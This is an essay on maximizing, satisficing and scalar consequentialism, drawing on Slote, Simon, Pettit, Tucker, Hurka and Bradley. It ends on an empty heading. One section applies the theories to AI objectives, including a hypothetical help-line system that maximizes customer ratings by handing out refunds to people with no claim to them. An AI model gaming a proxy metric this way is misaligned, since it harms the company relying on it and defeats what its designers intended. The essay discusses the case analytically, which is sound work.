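# Satisficing and scalar consequentialism as moderate objectives for AI

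## Maximizing, satisficing and scalar rules

Consequentialism is the family of moral theories on which the moral status of an act depends only on its consequences. Utilitarianism, its best-known member, goes back to Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who held that an act is right if and only if it brings about the greatest available balance of pleasure over pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks their theory into eleven claims and notes that most pairs are logically independent, so a philosopher can keep some and drop the rest. One of the eleven is maximization, the claim that an act is right only if it produces the best available outcome.

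Some consequentialists have dropped the requirement to produce the best outcome. Satisficing consequentialists hold that an act is permissible if its outcome is good enough, even when a better one was available. Michael Slote brought this idea into ethics in 1984 (Chappell, *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*), but economists already had it from Herbert Simon's 1955 work. Scalar consequentialists hold that acts are only better or worse than their alternatives, and that at the fundamental level none is right or wrong. Slote also set out this view, and Norcross's *Morality by degrees* (2020) defends it at book length. Maximizers, satisficers and scalar consequentialists can all be act-consequentialists, meaning that they judge an act by how good its own outcome is.

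### A ranking and a rule

An act-consequentialist theory combines a ranking of outcomes from best to worst with a rule for judging acts by that ranking. The ranking rests on a theory of value, an account of what makes a state of the world good, such as pleasure, satisfied preferences, or a wider set of goods that includes knowledge and fairness. PhilPapers' *Varieties of Consequentialism* defines the whole family by these two parts. In *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, Norcross (2006) calls the rule a function from the good to the right and says maximization has been the dominant function at least since Sidgwick.

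*Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* (2006) sets two conditions that a rule must meet. The first is that the value of the outcomes must fully determine which acts are permissible, so that two acts with equally good outcomes have the same status. A theory that obliged everyone to bring about the worst possible outcome would meet this condition, but the second condition excludes it by requiring that any available act more valuable than a permissible one also be permissible. The permissible options are therefore always the highest-ranked ones, down to some cutoff. Maximizers set the cutoff at the best outcome. Satisficers set it lower, at a threshold, the level at which an outcome counts as good enough, while scalar consequentialists don't divide the ranking into permissible and impermissible acts.

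Maximizing, satisficing and scalar consequentialism all rank acts in the same way. In *Is Norcross Right about Right?*, Kagan (2025) describes their shared claim that an act is morally better than its alternatives, and there is more moral reason to choose it, exactly to the extent that the world containing it is better. Maximizers and satisficers add different accounts of rightness to this ranking, while scalar consequentialists, on the strict reading, add none.

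### Four options

For example, a volunteer organizing help after a flood might have four plans, A, B, C and D, with outcomes worth 100, 90, 60 and 0. These values cover everything that matters, including the volunteer's own welfare. The satisficer's threshold is 80.

| Option | Value of outcome | Maximizing | Satisficing (threshold 80) | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Permissible, and obligatory | Permissible | Best, by 10 over B |
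| B | 90 | Wrong | Permissible | 10 worse than A, 30 better than C |
| C | 60 | Wrong | Wrong | 30 worse than B, 60 better than D |
| D | 0 | Wrong | Wrong | Worst, by 60 below C |

All three views agree on the order of the plans and the distances between them. A maximizer nevertheless classes both B and D as wrong, though B falls only 10 points short of the best plan and D achieves nothing. A satisficer sets a lower threshold for rightness but still classes both C and D as wrong, though they are 60 points apart. Norcross complains that for maximizers and satisficers alike "a moral miss is as good as a mile." They can reply that they still rank the plans and can call D a much worse wrong than C, but they can't make the difference between right and wrong itself a matter of degree.

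The rules also respond differently to changes in the available options. If plan A becomes unavailable, the maximizer must now call B obligatory, although B's outcome has not changed. A satisficer who keeps the threshold at 80 judges B as before, and the scalar comparison between B and C also stays the same. The satisficer's results do depend heavily on the threshold. At 100 the satisficer agrees with the maximizer about every plan, and at 0 every plan is permissible.

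So far the volunteer knows how each plan will turn out, but people seldom know this. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager, and a freak accident kills the teenager on the way. If an act's actual outcome determines whether it is right, Alice acted wrongly, although some utilitarians add that she is blameless. Other theorists rank options by expected value, the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If plan B had offered a 90 percent chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 10 percent chance of one worth 0, its expected value would be 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, the same as a guaranteed 90. Each of the three rules can be applied to either kind of ranking.

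### The demandingness objection

The usual reason for giving up maximization is the demandingness objection, which says that a moral theory requires too much of the people who follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man whose old shoes are dirty but serviceable. He would like a new pair for $100, but a charity could use that money to save someone's life. Giving the money away has the better outcome, so buying the shoes is wrong on the maximizing view. The same reasoning applies to his next $100, the evenings he spends watching television, and his choice of career.

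An act's burden is the welfare the agent loses by doing it, or the effort of will it takes. The burden of giving the money away is going without the shoes, plus whatever resolve it takes to leave the shop. Maximizers count this burden in the value of the outcome, where it weighs as much as the same loss to anybody else. The objection is that it should weigh more, or count in some other way.

Most people would call the gift supererogatory, meaning morally better than duty requires. Under a maximizing rule, no act is supererogatory, because the best act is already required. Under a satisficing rule, plan B is enough in the flood case, so a volunteer who takes on plan A goes beyond her duty. *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* reserves the term for optional acts that are significantly better than other permissible ones and involve significant sacrifice, so A would not qualify if it required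 no extra sacrifice from her. On a purely scalar view she has no duty to exceed, so A is better than B but not supererogatory.

The same paper separates three complaints that are often made together: maximizing utilitarianism demands excessive sacrifice, it leaves people too little freedom to choose, and it has no room for the supererogatory. Ethical egoism is open to the second complaint but not the first. An egoist who must always maximize his own well-being makes no excessive sacrifices, yet he hardly ever has more than one permissible option. The size of the sacrifice therefore depends on how outcomes are ranked as well as on the maximizing rule. A maximizing theory could avoid the first complaint by giving the agent's own well-being half of the total weight. Ranking outcomes only as good, neutral or bad would instead restore some freedom, because many options would tie for best. Neither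 change would make any permissible act better than another, so making room for the supererogatory requires changing the rule itself.

Under satisficing, the man may buy his shoes if the threshold is low enough, as Kagan notes, though doing too little good can still be wrong. Scalar consequentialists avoid the charge of excessive demands more directly because their theory makes no demands. They hold only that giving the $100 would be better. Case (2016), however, argues in *Rethinking Demandingness* that neither view is less demanding than maximizing.

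Some replies challenge the demandingness objection itself. Norcross considers it respectable to answer that morality just is very demanding. He points out that common sense once ranked women below men and some races below others, and that Aristotle and Hume went along with it. Chappell credits a further reply to David Sobel and Liam Murphy. If the affluent keep their money, the poor lose much more than the affluent would have lost by giving, so anyone who finds only the giving too demanding has already assumed that losses people impose on themselves matter more than losses they leave others to suffer. Defenders of the objection answer that the two kinds of loss do differ, because only the giver has to decide whether to comply, and only the giver could deserve blame for refusing.

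Chappell grants that this explains why self-imposed costs feel special, but doubts that it gives the affluent any reason to trust the feeling. He thinks critics of maximizing would do better to attack its structure, because it oddly draws the line between right and wrong just below the best possible act. Plan B would still be wrong if its outcome were worth 99.9. He illustrates this with someone who gets worked up over a penny lost in Utopia. This objection looks sounder because it does not rely on anyone's feelings about their own money, but it leaves open where the line should go, or whether there should be one.

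### From a theory of right action to a rule for a machine

The question arises for artificial intelligence because designers usually build AI systems to maximize something. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes the standard textbook picture, in which a rational agent seeks the best outcome or the best expected one. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, the system learns the policy, or mapping from situations to actions, that maximizes its expected total reward (Knoks and Slavkovik, *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, 2026). But nobody can write human values down precisely, and so, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes, developers often reward agents for goals that can diverge from what people care about. Such a measurable stand-in for what the designers want is called a proxy objective. Suppose the four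 figures are now customer ratings for an automated help line. Option B earns its 90 through good service, while option A earns 100 because the system gives refunds to people with no claim to them. A system that maximizes ratings chooses A, which the company never wanted, whereas one that accepts any rating of at least 80 might have chosen B. Real cases could be far worse. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any misspecification, however small, leaves room for some catastrophic proxy, though the proof does not show how likely training is to produce one.

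A theory of right action classifies or ranks options, but a machine needs a rule that selects one. The satisficer's theory permits both A and B, since both clear the threshold, and does not settle the choice between them. One machine might always take A, another might toss a coin, and a third might search until it found any option above 80. All three would comply with the theory, yet they would hand out very different numbers of refunds. The scalar theory settles even less. If an engineer fed its ranking into a program that picks the top-ranked option, the program would choose A every time, exactly as a maximizer would.

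Moral philosophers have long drawn a similar distinction for human agents. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, separates accounts of what makes acts right from procedures for making decisions, and argues that critics who attack utilitarianism as impractical confuse the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to investing, where total return is the criterion of a good investment but buying an index fund may be the best way to decide. The online essay *Act utilitarianism* imagines a gun with a misaligned sight, whose owner hits the target by aiming two feet to the right of it. Under a maximizing theory, it can likewise be wrong for people to try to maximize, because calculation is slow and people do it badly. A utilitarian who promises to watch a purse and then gives it to the first needy stranger also destroys the trust that later good depends on.

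So the selection rule need not match the theory of right action. Someone with a maximizing theory could favor building a machine that does not maximize, if it would bring about better results, and a satisficer could end up with a machine that maximizes. A high reward is also not a moral verdict. Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish deontic categories such as right and wrong, which do not come in degrees, from evaluative ones such as good and better, which do. A reward also comes in degrees, but it is only the output of a function that people wrote or a system learned. Knoks and Slavkovik call "it maximized the reward" an uninformative justification for a decision.

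With language models, developers can also supply a moral theory as text. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with a small model, Mistral 7B, in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They wrote a consequentialist constitution, had a much larger model use it to criticize and revise answers to harmful requests, and fine-tuned the small model on 1,000 examples, half of them revised answers and half ordinary helpful ones. Even when the revised answers came from a single category of harm, the trained model agreed significantly more with consequentialist statements than with deontological ones, which put duties and rules before results. The training changed the model's answers and which moral statements it endorses, but the model never had to score the outcomes of several options and choose among them. Training a model this way on a constitution that praised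 satisficing would therefore not install a threshold of 80, or any other threshold.

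## Whether choosing less than the best needs a further reason

Herbert Simon devised his procedure for people who cannot work out which option is best. Standard economic theory assumes that a chooser can value every possible outcome, rank those values, and often assign each outcome a probability. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon saw no evidence that people do this when a choice is at all complex. He suggested that they set a threshold, which he called an aspiration level, then examine their options in turn and take the first that reaches it. The threshold rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

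Looking for a good enough option instead of the best one can save a great deal of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. When he looked for a good move rather than the best one in two positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each.

He also described a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 would both satisfy him, and a critic could object that any rational seller prefers the $25,000. Simon replied that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse the $16,000 before he learns whether anyone will pay more. If several arrive on the same day, he takes the highest. Simon wrote in 1959 that a firm with several known options at or above its aspiration level likewise picks the best of them. Simon's satisficer stops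 searching early, but he never turns down a better option he already has.

A seller who knows the odds can even set his aspiration level, the lowest price he will accept, by maximizing. Simon showed that the best level on any day equals the price the seller can expect to get if he does not sell that day. Suppose that one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and that he has to sell by the third day. On the third day he takes whatever he is offered, which averages $15,000, so on the second day he should refuse anything lower. His expected price at the start of the second day is therefore ($18,000 + $15,000 + $15,000) / 3 = $16,000, so on the first day he should refuse anything below that. Simon doubted that real sellers have this much information. He pictured them starting with a high price and adjusting it as they watch the offers, without calculating probabilities.

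### Slote's cases

Michael Slote's 1984 paper defended a stronger claim, that a person may knowingly pass over a better option because a worse one is good enough. His example is a house seller who asks a good price and does not try for more because his wants are modest. Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, rules out the usual explanations by specifying that the seller isn't afraid the house won't sell, doesn't think a higher price would be more trouble than it's worth, and isn't so rich that extra money would be useless to him. In a revised version, an agent brings the seller a firm offer that he considers good enough, and he accepts at once. The buyer thinks the seller may be out of town and is happy to wait a few days for an answer, so a delay would risk nothing and might bring a higher bid.

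The case of the declined snack involves no search. An office worker who had a good lunch is neither hungry nor full by mid-afternoon. She has a refrigerator of free snacks next to her desk and knows she would enjoy a candy bar. She isn't dieting, busy or saving her appetite for dinner, but she doesn't take one, because she is fine as she is. Someone following Simon's rule for firms would have taken the candy bar, since it is the best of the known options.

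Slote argued that common-sense morality also permits choosing less than the best when the good at stake is other people's. The manager of a resort hotel finds a poor family whose car has broken down outside and gives them a free cabin for the night. She picks the first suitable one on her list of empty cabins, though there may be a better one further down. A battlefield medic treats the first badly wounded soldier he comes to, without checking whether someone nearby is in a worse state. A warrior with one wish to make for his family asks that they be comfortably off, though he could have asked for far more. Few people would say that any of the three acted wrongly.

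No one in Slote's examples is avoiding a sacrifice by choosing less than the best. The manager could finish reading the list in a minute, and a large wish takes no more effort to make than a small one. Slote's case therefore does not rest on the demandingness objection, and replies to that objection do not answer his case. For example, a maximizer who says that morality is demanding has not explained why it was wrong to give the family a good cabin.

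Slote's cases do not all support him equally. The manager and the medic stop searching, like Simon's seller, and neither turns down an option known to be better. The medic also has an excellent reason to stop, since the soldier in front of him may die while he looks further. Only the warrior rejects something he knows to be better, so the moral side of the argument depends on a fairy tale. Slote thinks fairy tales are useful here because the stakes are so large. It is debatable whether a person who skips a candy bar has lost anything, but someone who asks only for modest comfort has plainly given up a good deal. He adds that fairy tales often moralize about human folly but do not usually present the modest wish as foolish.

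Slote found forerunners of satisficing morality in Bentham and Karl Popper. Bentham, in one formulation, approved of any act that adds more to happiness than it takes away. Popper wanted to replace the pursuit of the greatest happiness with the relief of suffering. On either view, an agent can do enough without doing the most good available.

Slote also limits his claim. If the seller has firm offers of both $80,000 and $90,000, he can take the $90,000, even if $80,000 would have satisfied him. Slote considers it a form of "grubbing" to strive for a higher price, but not to accept one, and the seller might someday need the extra $10,000. This limit makes the seller more believable, but it also makes him very similar to Simon's seller, who would have taken the $90,000 too.

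### Pettit's two theses

Philip Pettit replied to Slote in the same volume. He grants (thesis A) that a maximizer may have good reason to adopt satisficing as a policy, because it makes decisions easier to compute and brings a habit of moderation that a person may value. But he argues (thesis B) that anyone who prefers less than the best without some such reason is irrational. In the house sale, a seller who stops looking so that he can spend his time better elsewhere falls under thesis A. A genuine satisficer, according to *We Are Optimizers*, would stop even if the time saved had no greater purpose. Most philosophers and economists who accept satisficing accept only the instrumental kind. Slote (2004), in *Two Views of Satisficing*, acknowledges that his own is "decidedly the minority view."

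Pettit argues for thesis B by distinguishing a reason to choose an option from a reason to choose it over another. The warrior has a reason to choose moderate wealth, because it is good enough. But great wealth is also good enough, so he has no reason to choose moderate wealth over great wealth, and he has an obvious reason to choose great wealth instead.

Another argument for thesis B is that satisficing resembles weakness of will. On the philosopher Donald Davidson's account, people are weak-willed when they intentionally do one thing while believing that they could do something better. Someone who rates a large fortune above a small one and then asks for the small one seems to do this. Slote answers that such a person has ranked the results, not the acts of choosing. He can believe that more money would make him better off and still believe that asking for less was the best thing to do,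 just as people who sacrifice themselves for others can think they acted for the best. That is a fair answer about personal rationality, but an act-consequentialist can hardly use it, because she ranks acts by their results. She has to say that the warrior did something less good but was permitted to do it.

If thesis B is true, maximizers still need to explain why the people in Slote's examples seem reasonable. Following Pettit, they can suggest that the person with a wish is afraid of offending whoever grants it, or thinks great wealth would corrupt or bore him. He would then be asking for what is best for him, all things considered. Similarly, the office worker may see no gain in the pleasure of a candy bar just then, or she may value not being someone who eats whatever is within reach, which is the habit of moderation from thesis A.

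Slote accepts that some people have such motives but sees no ground for insisting that everyone does. He compares this insistence to the old argument that altruists must be pursuing their own good, since they are doing what they most want to do. Few philosophers still find that argument convincing, because what a person wants can differ from what benefits him. So the worker may not want the candy bar and still miss a pleasure by declining it. Slote seems right that people sometimes pass up what would be better for them without any ulterior purpose. But it doesn't follow that they are rational to do so, and thesis B denies only that they are rational.

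How much the snack case shows also depends on what makes a life go well. *Satisficing and substantive values* (2014) points out that a formal principle can be plausible with one theory of value and implausible with another. Nietzsche wanted society to maximize the excellence of its few most excellent members, which is at least intelligible, but nobody is drawn to maximizing the happiness of the happiest. The paper finds one form of satisficing, with a fixed threshold, very attractive if the good is subjective, and cites Slote's examples in support. The snack case involves only a candy bar, so it is a poor test of whether people may also settle for good enough in knowledge or achievement.

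### Having more than one needs

Slote also answered Pettit's demand for a reason, first by denying that a rational choice always needs one. A person facing two equally good options may simply take either. If they needed a reason to choose, they would be stuck like Buridan's ass, which starves between two identical piles of hay. Slote recalls reading that the British politician Arthur Balfour once spent twenty minutes looking for a reason to take the left or the right staircase to a party. But ties are a weak precedent for choosing less than the best, because Balfour had no reason to prefer either staircase, whereas the warrior has a reason to prefer great wealth and goes against it.

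Slote's other answer is better, because it gives the reason Pettit says is missing. A moderate person can reject great wealth because it is much more than she needs. This reason won't persuade someone who always wants the most, but the reasons for helping a stranger don't persuade an egoist either. To show that a lack of need counts as a reason, Slote describes a person who may have one or two free copies of the morning paper. Nobody else will go short and the second copy is no trouble to carry, yet many people would take only one. They would be equally well off with two, so their own well-being can't be their reason for taking one.

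A maximizer might concede this but say that lack of need only breaks ties between acts that produce equal well-being. Slote compares this to Sidgwick's view, which used equality to choose between acts only when they produced the same total happiness. Slote finds that view unstable because equality either has no weight of its own or has enough to be more than a tiebreaker, and he thinks the same is true of lack of need. His argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because a real consideration can still have very little weight.

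Slote argues that being satisfied with one's present state is itself a further reason to stay in it. In one example, a nervous new hotel employee offers to swap a guest's newspaper for an identical copy, and the guest says he is doing fine with the one he has. The guest needs a paper, so lack of need can't explain his refusal. The office worker can appeal both to her satisfaction with her present state and to her lack of need. The warrior can appeal only to lack of need, because any wish would change his family's position.

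Thesis B condemns people who choose less than the best for no further reason. In these replies, Slote gives the people in his cases further reasons. If those reasons are good, the cases are no longer counterexamples to thesis B.

### Motivated submaximization and true satisficing

Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, argues that the two sides have partly been talking past each other. He considers only people who know exactly what their options are and how they rank. Such a person might choose less than the best in two ways. In motivated submaximization, she aims at as much of some good as she can get but accepts less because of a countervailing consideration. In satisficing proper, she aims only at a certain amount of the good, purely for its own sake, and takes a lesser option because it gives her that amount.

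Tucker lists four considerations that philosophers commonly accept as grounds for motivated submaximization:

- There may be no best option, as when a genie offers any level of well-being and a higher one is always available.
- A person may favor her family over a greater benefit to everyone else.
- She may be pursuing two goods that have no common measure, so that getting the most of one means accepting less of the other.
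- The best outcome may require violating somebody's rights.

None of these gives anyone a reason to aim for a merely good enough outcome for its own sake. A person who refuses to torture for the greater good still wants as much good as she can get without torture.

On Tucker's reading, even Slote defends something much closer to motivated submaximization. His moderate person prefers the better option, other things being equal, and takes less only because not needing the better option counts against taking it. Pettit's thesis B concerns people who have no such reason against the better option, so it is compatible with Slote's view of the snack.

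That leaves satisficing proper without a positive argument, but Tucker thinks the case against it is no better. The most widely endorsed objection has two premises. The first is that there is always some reason to choose a better option over one that is good enough. The second is that someone who has a reason to choose one option over another may do otherwise only if she has a countervailing consideration. Together, these premises rule out satisficing.

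Tucker accepts that there is always a reason to choose the better option, but denies that choosing a worse one always takes a countervailing reason. He distinguishes a reason's requiring strength from its justifying strength. A reason with requiring strength makes it inappropriate not to choose an option, unless something weighs against it. For example, the great pain an operation would cause requires a patient to refuse it unless she has some reason to go ahead, such as that it will save her life. A reason with justifying strength makes it appropriate to choose an option, unless something requires not choosing it. Under Tucker's proposal, Asymmetry, improvements below the threshold both justify and require, while improvements above it only justify. In the flood example, where the threshold was 80, the volunteer would have to act on her reason to prefer plan B to plan C unless something weighed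 against it, but she could ignore her reason to prefer plan A to plan B even if nothing did.

He also answers the charge that a satisficer's choices defeat her own ends. If someone ultimately wants the best possible life and picks 9 million units of well-being over 9 million and one for no reason, she does act against her aim. But if all she ultimately wants is at least 9 million units, the smaller amount is enough. Consistency between means and ends cannot settle whether it makes sense to want no more than that.

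Tucker calls the result a kind of stalemate, with no good argument for or against the claim that satisficing can be appropriate. He says the objectors never defend their demand for a countervailing consideration, and that if satisficers believe Asymmetry, anyone who assumes this demand is already assuming that satisficers are wrong. He hasn't shown that Asymmetry is true, either. He is sympathetic to satisficing but says a positive argument for it will have to wait.

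The stalemate matters more for morality than for choices about snacks. Under act-consequentialism, the value of the outcomes settles which acts are permissible, so lack of need cannot count as a separate reason against choosing the best outcome. If the theorist counts it as part of the outcome's value instead, the warrior's modest wish may be the best one, and a maximizer would approve of it. A satisficing consequentialist who thinks he may knowingly choose a worse outcome therefore needs something like Asymmetry. Asymmetry is much harder to believe when somebody else bears the loss than when a worker skips a candy bar and only he goes without. Ben Bradley's counterexamples to satisficing consequentialism rely on this difference.

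## Where to set the level that counts as good enough

The flood example gave no reason for setting the threshold at 80 rather than 70 or 95. Before picking a number, a satisficer has to decide what it measures. Thomas Hurka, in *Satisficing and substantive values*, distinguishes two kinds of threshold. An outcome meets an absolute threshold if it reaches a certain level of goodness, whatever else was available, and a comparative threshold if it is reasonably close to the best outcome the agent could have brought about.

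Suppose the absolute threshold is 80, and the comparative threshold is 80 percent of the largest improvement the agent could make. If the current value is 20 and she could raise it to 90, she must reach 80 on the absolute view and 76 on the comparative view, so neither requires her to reach 90. If the value is 10 and she can raise it only to 50, the absolute view requires 50, just as maximizing would, while the comparative view requires 42. If the value is 85 and she could raise it to 185, she may do nothing on the absolute view but must reach 165 on the comparative view.

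An absolute threshold is therefore strict when things are bad and lenient when they are good, so it does not answer the demandingness objection well. The man who wants new shoes lives in a world with a lot of poverty. If the threshold applies to the state of the world, and the world will stay below it whatever he does, he has to do all the good he can, and buying the shoes is as wrong as it was under maximizing.

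### Bradley's formulas

Ben Bradley's *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006) formulates several versions of the view and argues that each permits people to prevent better outcomes. In the table, V(a) is the value of act a's outcome, "best" and "worst" are the values of the best and worst available outcomes, and n is a number the theorist must supply. The last two columns apply each version to a choice among four options.

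| Version | Act a is permissible if | Permitted from 100, 95, 60, −100 | Permitted from 100, 95, 60, −900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level, n = 80 | V(a) ≥ n, or no option is better than a | 100, 95 | 100, 95 |
| Fraction of the gap, n = 0.1 | V(a) ≥ best − n × (best − worst) | 100, 95 | 100, 95, 60 |
| Fixed distance, n = 20 | V(a) ≥ best − n | 100, 95 | 100, 95 |
| Combined, level 80 or distance 20 | a passes either test | 100, 95 | 100, 95 |

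The fraction version gives the wrong result in the last column. When the worst option is −100, the gap between best and worst is 200, so the bar is a tenth of that, or 20, below the best option's 100, which puts it at 80. When the worst option is −900, the gap is 1,000 and the bar falls to 0. The option worth 60 then becomes permissible because the agent could have done something terrible, even though she never intended to. Almost everyone could do something terrible on almost any day, so in practice this bar would usually be very low.

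Hurka's comparative threshold avoids the problem by measuring improvement from the present situation instead of from the worst option. If things now stand at 0, 80 percent of the best improvement is 80 in both columns. But people can then dispute the starting point. If the river is still rising, the volunteer could measure from the town's condition this morning or from what its condition will be tonight if she stays at home.

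A fixed level doesn't depend on the worst option or the starting point, but it needs a scale on which 80 stands for the same amount of good in every choice. If an analyst instead scores each decision separately, giving the worst option 0 and the best 100, her level of 80 is really the fraction version with n = 0.2.

A fixed level also needs a fallback for cases where no option reaches it. If the level is 80 and the options are worth 60, 40 and −100, the agent would otherwise act wrongly whatever she did. The clause "or no option is better than a" permits her to take the option worth 60 but nothing less, so she must maximize whenever every option falls below the level.

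The fixed-distance version needs no fallback, because the best option always qualifies, but its margin stays at 20 whatever the stakes. When the options range from 5 down to −5, all of them are within 20 of the best, so the agent may choose the most harmful one. When the best option is worth a million, the agent must achieve at least 999,980, which is hardly less demanding than maximizing.

Under the combined view, an act is permissible if it passes either an absolute or a comparative test. Hurka finds both kinds of claim in Slote's writings and notes that together they relax maximizing in both possible ways. If the options are worth 60, 45 and −100, an absolute test set at 80 requires the option worth 60, while the combined view also permits the one worth 45. The drawback is that, because passing either test is enough, the combined view permits even the most harmful option when the stakes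 are small.

Peter Vallentyne suggests other formulas in *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism*, without choosing among them. One sets the bar at 80 percent of the best available value. For the flood plans, worth 100, 90, 60 and 0, the bar is 80. But suppose someone also counts 100 points of well-being that the town will enjoy whichever plan the volunteer chooses. The plans are then worth 200, 190, 160 and 100, and the bar rises to 160, so plan C becomes permissible even though its effects are the same. If the best option is worth −100, the bar is −80, and no option reaches it.

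Another of his formulas permits any option at least as valuable as 80 percent of the options. Plan B is at least as good as three of the four plans, or 75 percent, so it fails. If the volunteer thinks of a fifth plan that is worthless, B is at least as good as four of the five, or 80 percent, and passes. This test is easy to manipulate, and it also depends on how one counts options. Staying home in the kitchen and staying home in the garden could count as one worthless plan or two.

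Bradley also considers versions that set the required level for total well-being after the act, rather than for the good the act itself does. Suppose the town's well-being stands at 500 and the volunteer can add 100, 90, 60 or nothing. If she must leave the town at 550 or higher, any of the first three options is enough. If a stranger's donation has already raised the town to 560, she need not do anything. That seems reasonable, since what she owes the town plausibly depends on how much help it still needs. However, the rule would also permit her to undo 10 points of the stranger's work, because the town would still be at 550.

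Another version sets a threshold for each person's welfare after the act. If the threshold is 50, an act that leaves two people at 60 each passes, while one that leaves them at 150 and 45 fails, even though its total is 195 rather than 120. This protects the person who would have ended up at 45. But if value is total welfare, this version violates one of the two conditions from the start of this discussion, that any act more valuable than a permissible one must also be permissible. It would also constantly need a fallback, because in a world of billions somebody will be below 50 whatever anyone does, so no act will pass. If the fallback is to do as much good as possible, this version will nearly always require the same acts as maximizing.

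### When there is no best option

In Tucker's example, a genie offers a man any level of well-being, without limit. There is no best wish, so maximizing makes every wish wrong. Comparative thresholds don't help. No wish is within 20 points of the best, because every wish falls more than 20 points short of some other wish. Nor can the threshold be a tenth of the gap between best and worst, because that gap has no finite size. A fixed level of 80 avoids this problem because any wish worth at least 80 is permissible.

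Gustaf Arrhenius replied that a similar problem returns for absolute thresholds. Suppose the wisher can choose 79, 79.9, 79.99 and so on, getting closer to the threshold of 80 but never reaching it. No option meets the threshold, so the fallback applies. The fallback permits only an option that no other option beats, and there isn't one, so every wish is wrong again.

The combined view can handle both cases with a small change. It can measure distance from the lowest value that no option exceeds, instead of from the best option. In Arrhenius's case that value is 80, and every wish on his list is within 20 of it and so is permissible. If the options' values have no upper limit, some options must reach the fixed level. The agent therefore always has a permissible option.

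The unlimited wish shows that maximizing cannot be the right rule for every conceivable choice, but not that anyone may take less than the best when a best option exists. Choices with no best option are also hard to find in real life.

### Happiness and achievement

Even a well-behaved formula may suit some goods better than others. Hurka favors absolute thresholds only for subjective goods such as pleasure, but he applies them to other people's good as well as one's own. He thinks people must do what they can to make others reasonably happy, but need not make them ecstatic. A colleague would therefore have to help the office worker if she were miserable, but he has no duty to fetch her a candy bar.

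He rejects comparative thresholds for the same goods. If someone is in intense pain and a bystander could end all of it without sacrificing anything, a comparative threshold allows the bystander to relieve, say, 80 percent and leave the rest. If a hundred people are in pain, it allows the bystander to help eighty and leave the other twenty in pain.

Hurka thinks maximizing is more plausible for perfectionist goods, such as knowledge and achievement. He assumes that people have a duty to develop their talents for its own sake. Someone like Bach or Einstein could reach any ordinary threshold of achievement with little effort, and an absolute satisficer would have to say that he had then done his duty. If the threshold were high enough to require more of Bach, almost no one else could reach it. Hurka finds it unacceptable that the duty should end soonest for the most gifted. He allows that Bach's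 music also benefits its listeners, but thinks the judgment holds even if we ignore that benefit.

Hurka also draws on ordinary language. People hope to be happy, not as happy as possible, whereas the Olympic motto is "Faster, Higher, Stronger." The philosopher Joseph Raz called happiness a satiable value, meaning that it can be fully satisfied. Hurka agrees only in part, since a happy person can become happier, but he thinks no one has a duty to make her happier.

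The linguistic evidence is weak, as the utilitarian slogan about "the greatest happiness" shows, and Hurka claims only that the balance of intuitions favors a different principle for each kind of good. The example of Bach won't persuade people who doubt that anyone owes it to himself to write cantatas. The argument about pain is stronger, because it assumes only that pain is bad and that relieving it requires no sacrifice. If Hurka is right about both kinds of good, someone who values happiness and knowledge cannot set one threshold for their total, because he needs a threshold for happiness and none for knowledge.

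### Letting context set the level

Jenkins and Nolan (2010), in *Maximising, Satisficing and Context*, proposed that context determines what counts as good enough. That context could be the agent's own circumstances, such as how many people need help and who else is available, or the circumstances of the people discussing her act. Vallentyne is referring to the agent's circumstances when he reports the view that, above some "perhaps context-specific" level, the value of consequences no longer affects whether an act is permissible, though it can still make the act more desirable. For example, Vallentyne has a reason to wrap his wife's birthday present carefully, because it will please her, but wrapping it carelessly would not be wrong.

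The meaning of many everyday words depends on the speakers' context. Björnsson (2019), in *Contextualism in Ethics*, suggests that "good" means roughly "such as to satisfy requirement R," where R varies between conversations. Tourists planning a day at the beach can truthfully call the weather good while farmers worried about their crops truthfully deny it. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, treats "right" similarly, though he doesn't think rightness belongs in fundamental moral theory. On his account, an act is right if and only if it is at least as good as "the appropriate alternative," and the people in the conversation usually have a rough, unspoken agreement about which alternative that is. If the flood volunteers all take plan B to be the least that anyone should do, they speak truly when they call A and B right and C wrong.

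In *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objects that it is hard to specify the context or the appropriate alternative. Reasonable people can disagree about which alternative is appropriate, and Norcross gives no general guidelines for choosing one. Sinnott-Armstrong prefers to say that B is right as opposed to C and wrong as opposed to A, without calling either comparison the appropriate one. This avoids the difficulty but gives up the single threshold that a satisficer wants.

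Another objection concerns disagreement. If Alexander calls seven-year-old Beth tall, nobody objects that she is shorter than most adults. But if one group calls plan B right and a stricter group calls it wrong, each will think the other mistaken, even though both claims may be true on the contextual account. Björnsson reports experiments that partly answer this objection. The further apart two parties' moral outlooks are, the less inclined people are to say that one of them must be wrong, though they still say that the two disagree. A contextualist can explain this disagreement as a practical conflict over what to do and which behavior to support in public.

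A worse difficulty for a satisficer is that a threshold set by conversational context has little authority. A club of misers could agree that giving a dollar a year is plenty, and they would be right by their own standard. Chappell says that a line drawn this way is merely conventional, and that agents would be making a mistake if they cared about it. Conversational context may well explain how people use the words "good enough," but the volunteer who wonders whether plan B is good enough wants to know more than how her friends use the words. The agent's own circumstances are a better basis for the threshold, though a satisficer still has to say which of them matter and how much.

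### Whether every cutoff is arbitrary

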